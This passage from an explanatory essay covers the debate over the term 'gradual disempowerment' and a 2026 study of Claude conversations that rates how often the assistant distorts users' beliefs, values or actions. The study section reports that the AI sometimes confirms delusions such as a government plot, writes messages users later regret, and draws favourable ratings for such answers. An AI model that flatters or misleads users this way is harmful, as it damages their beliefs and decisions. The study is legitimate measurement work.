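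They also disagreed about what to say instead. Ngo had planned to avoid the term and put his own research under headings such as "understanding power". Kulveit objected that gradual disempowerment is a dynamic, while understanding power is an area of study, so one can't replace the other. An economist who gave up the word "inflation" couldn't use "monetary economics" instead. Without the term, people would have to invent another word for the dynamic or stop thinking about it. Kulveit thought avoiding the term for reasons like Ngo's was unhealthy, and that "understanding power" was too vague to bring researchers together.

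Kulveit and his co-authors call the field "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", meaning the stable arrangements a civilisation might settle into after AGI. Kulveit said it would often have been easier to use their paper's name as a brand. The label is clumsy, but it leaves open whether the arrangements are good or bad, so a researcher who thinks people would keep their power could work under it too.

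Ngo praised this choice and conceded that avoiding the term altogether would be "too strong". He would use it for the specific threat but not as a heading for a group of people or ideas. For the heading, he suggested something like "empowering humans", which could grow into a research field that addresses both takeover and gradual disempowerment. *Human empowerment in an AI society* similarly uses "human empowerment" in its title and "gradual disempowerment" for the idea in the 2025 paper.

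This is a sensible compromise, and it leaves the two men disagreeing mainly about how other people will behave. It would solve most of Greenblatt's problem, since the phrase would again refer to one thesis, but two researchers can't make everyone else adopt the compromise.

### Would present-day harms take over the debate?

Other participants feared that people who mainly want to discuss AI's present-day harms would take over the term. Gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen in small steps, so anyone explaining it has to discuss fairly small harms that already exist. In the list, the co-author also notes that one could argue the process is already under way through advertising, corporate media and money in politics.

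One participant thought this would at best divert resources from useful work on existential risk. At worst, the issue would become partisan, with one political side in favour of handing power to AI and the other against it. The side against it would then take on so many other causes that it could not act effectively on this one.

Kasirzadeh hopes for the opposite, that a shared way of describing risk will bring the two camps together and end what she calls the "risk fragmentation problem". The two sides of this dispute could therefore disagree about whether the same event is a failure or a success.

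For the worried participants, success would mean that money and talent went to preventing a permanent loss of control, and that people of all political views could support that work. For Kasirzadeh, it would mean that researchers on bias, privacy, jobs and extinction compared their findings, and that regulators watched how the harms combine. Suppose a foundation sets up a $10 million fund for gradual disempowerment and spends $8 million of it on research into unfair hiring software. The worried participants would say the fund had been captured. Kasirzadeh might welcome the spending, but only if the research examined how unfair hiring weakens society as a whole.

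Both sides could support a study of whether people shut out of work by algorithms also vote less or stop organising. Their main disagreement is over whether a broad coalition could win stronger laws, as Kasirzadeh's approach implies, or could turn a danger to everyone into one party's issue. American climate policy is a discouraging precedent, because laws became much harder to pass once the subject became partisan.

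### What the study of Claude conversations measured

The word "disempowerment" has also acquired a meaning that has little to do with speed. On 27 January 2026, researchers including Douglas and Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, submitted *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

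The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model first removed conversations that were almost irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk. The researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations, and didn't read users' conversations without permission. They usually couldn't see users' real values or later actions, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

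Severe cases were rare, according to Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study:

| Kind of risk | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | A user relies on the AI for all moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

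Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

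Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and, in some cases, had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had written, which they immediately regretted. These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

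However, the rates for severe potential could be too high. In a discussion under *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, the forum announcement of the study, a reader who had seen only the abstract said that a person would probably misread more than one in a thousand harmless conversations as deeply manipulative. The rate for severely distorted beliefs works out to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations, so even a tiny error rate could explain many of them. The researchers compared the ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level. This supports the overall pattern, but it doesn't show how many "severe" cases were really moderate. The researchers warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

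The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The people who give ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, so the increase doesn't establish that gradual disempowerment is speeding up.

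The users' ratings may be the most important result for the older debate. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving favorable ratings. A thumbs up is a proxy for whether an answer helped, but in these cases it rewards answers that may have done harm. This is a single-conversation version of the problem Christiano described in 2019.

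Training on human preferences wouldn't necessarily make disempowerment worse. The researchers had an AI model generate 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers. They then used a standard preference model, which predicts what people will like, to choose among up to 32 answers to each conversation. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as those picked without the preference model.

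The study provides little evidence about whether humanity is losing influence over the economy, the state or culture. It describes the 2025 scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than situational disempowerment, and suggests only that one might contribute to the other. A man who believes a chatbot's false claim that his wife is plotting against him is situationally disempowered, even if he keeps his job, his vote and his savings. An engineer who understands that AI will soon do her job may not be disempowered in this sense, though she is about to lose the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues think protects her.

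One reader of the announcement asked why the researchers had left out help with coding. The choice makes sense for their purposes, because people rarely ask an AI to settle their values while fixing a program. But it removes some of the conversations most relevant to gradual disempowerment, since software development is work that companies used to pay people to do. It was also the most common subject in the study, at about 40% of conversations.
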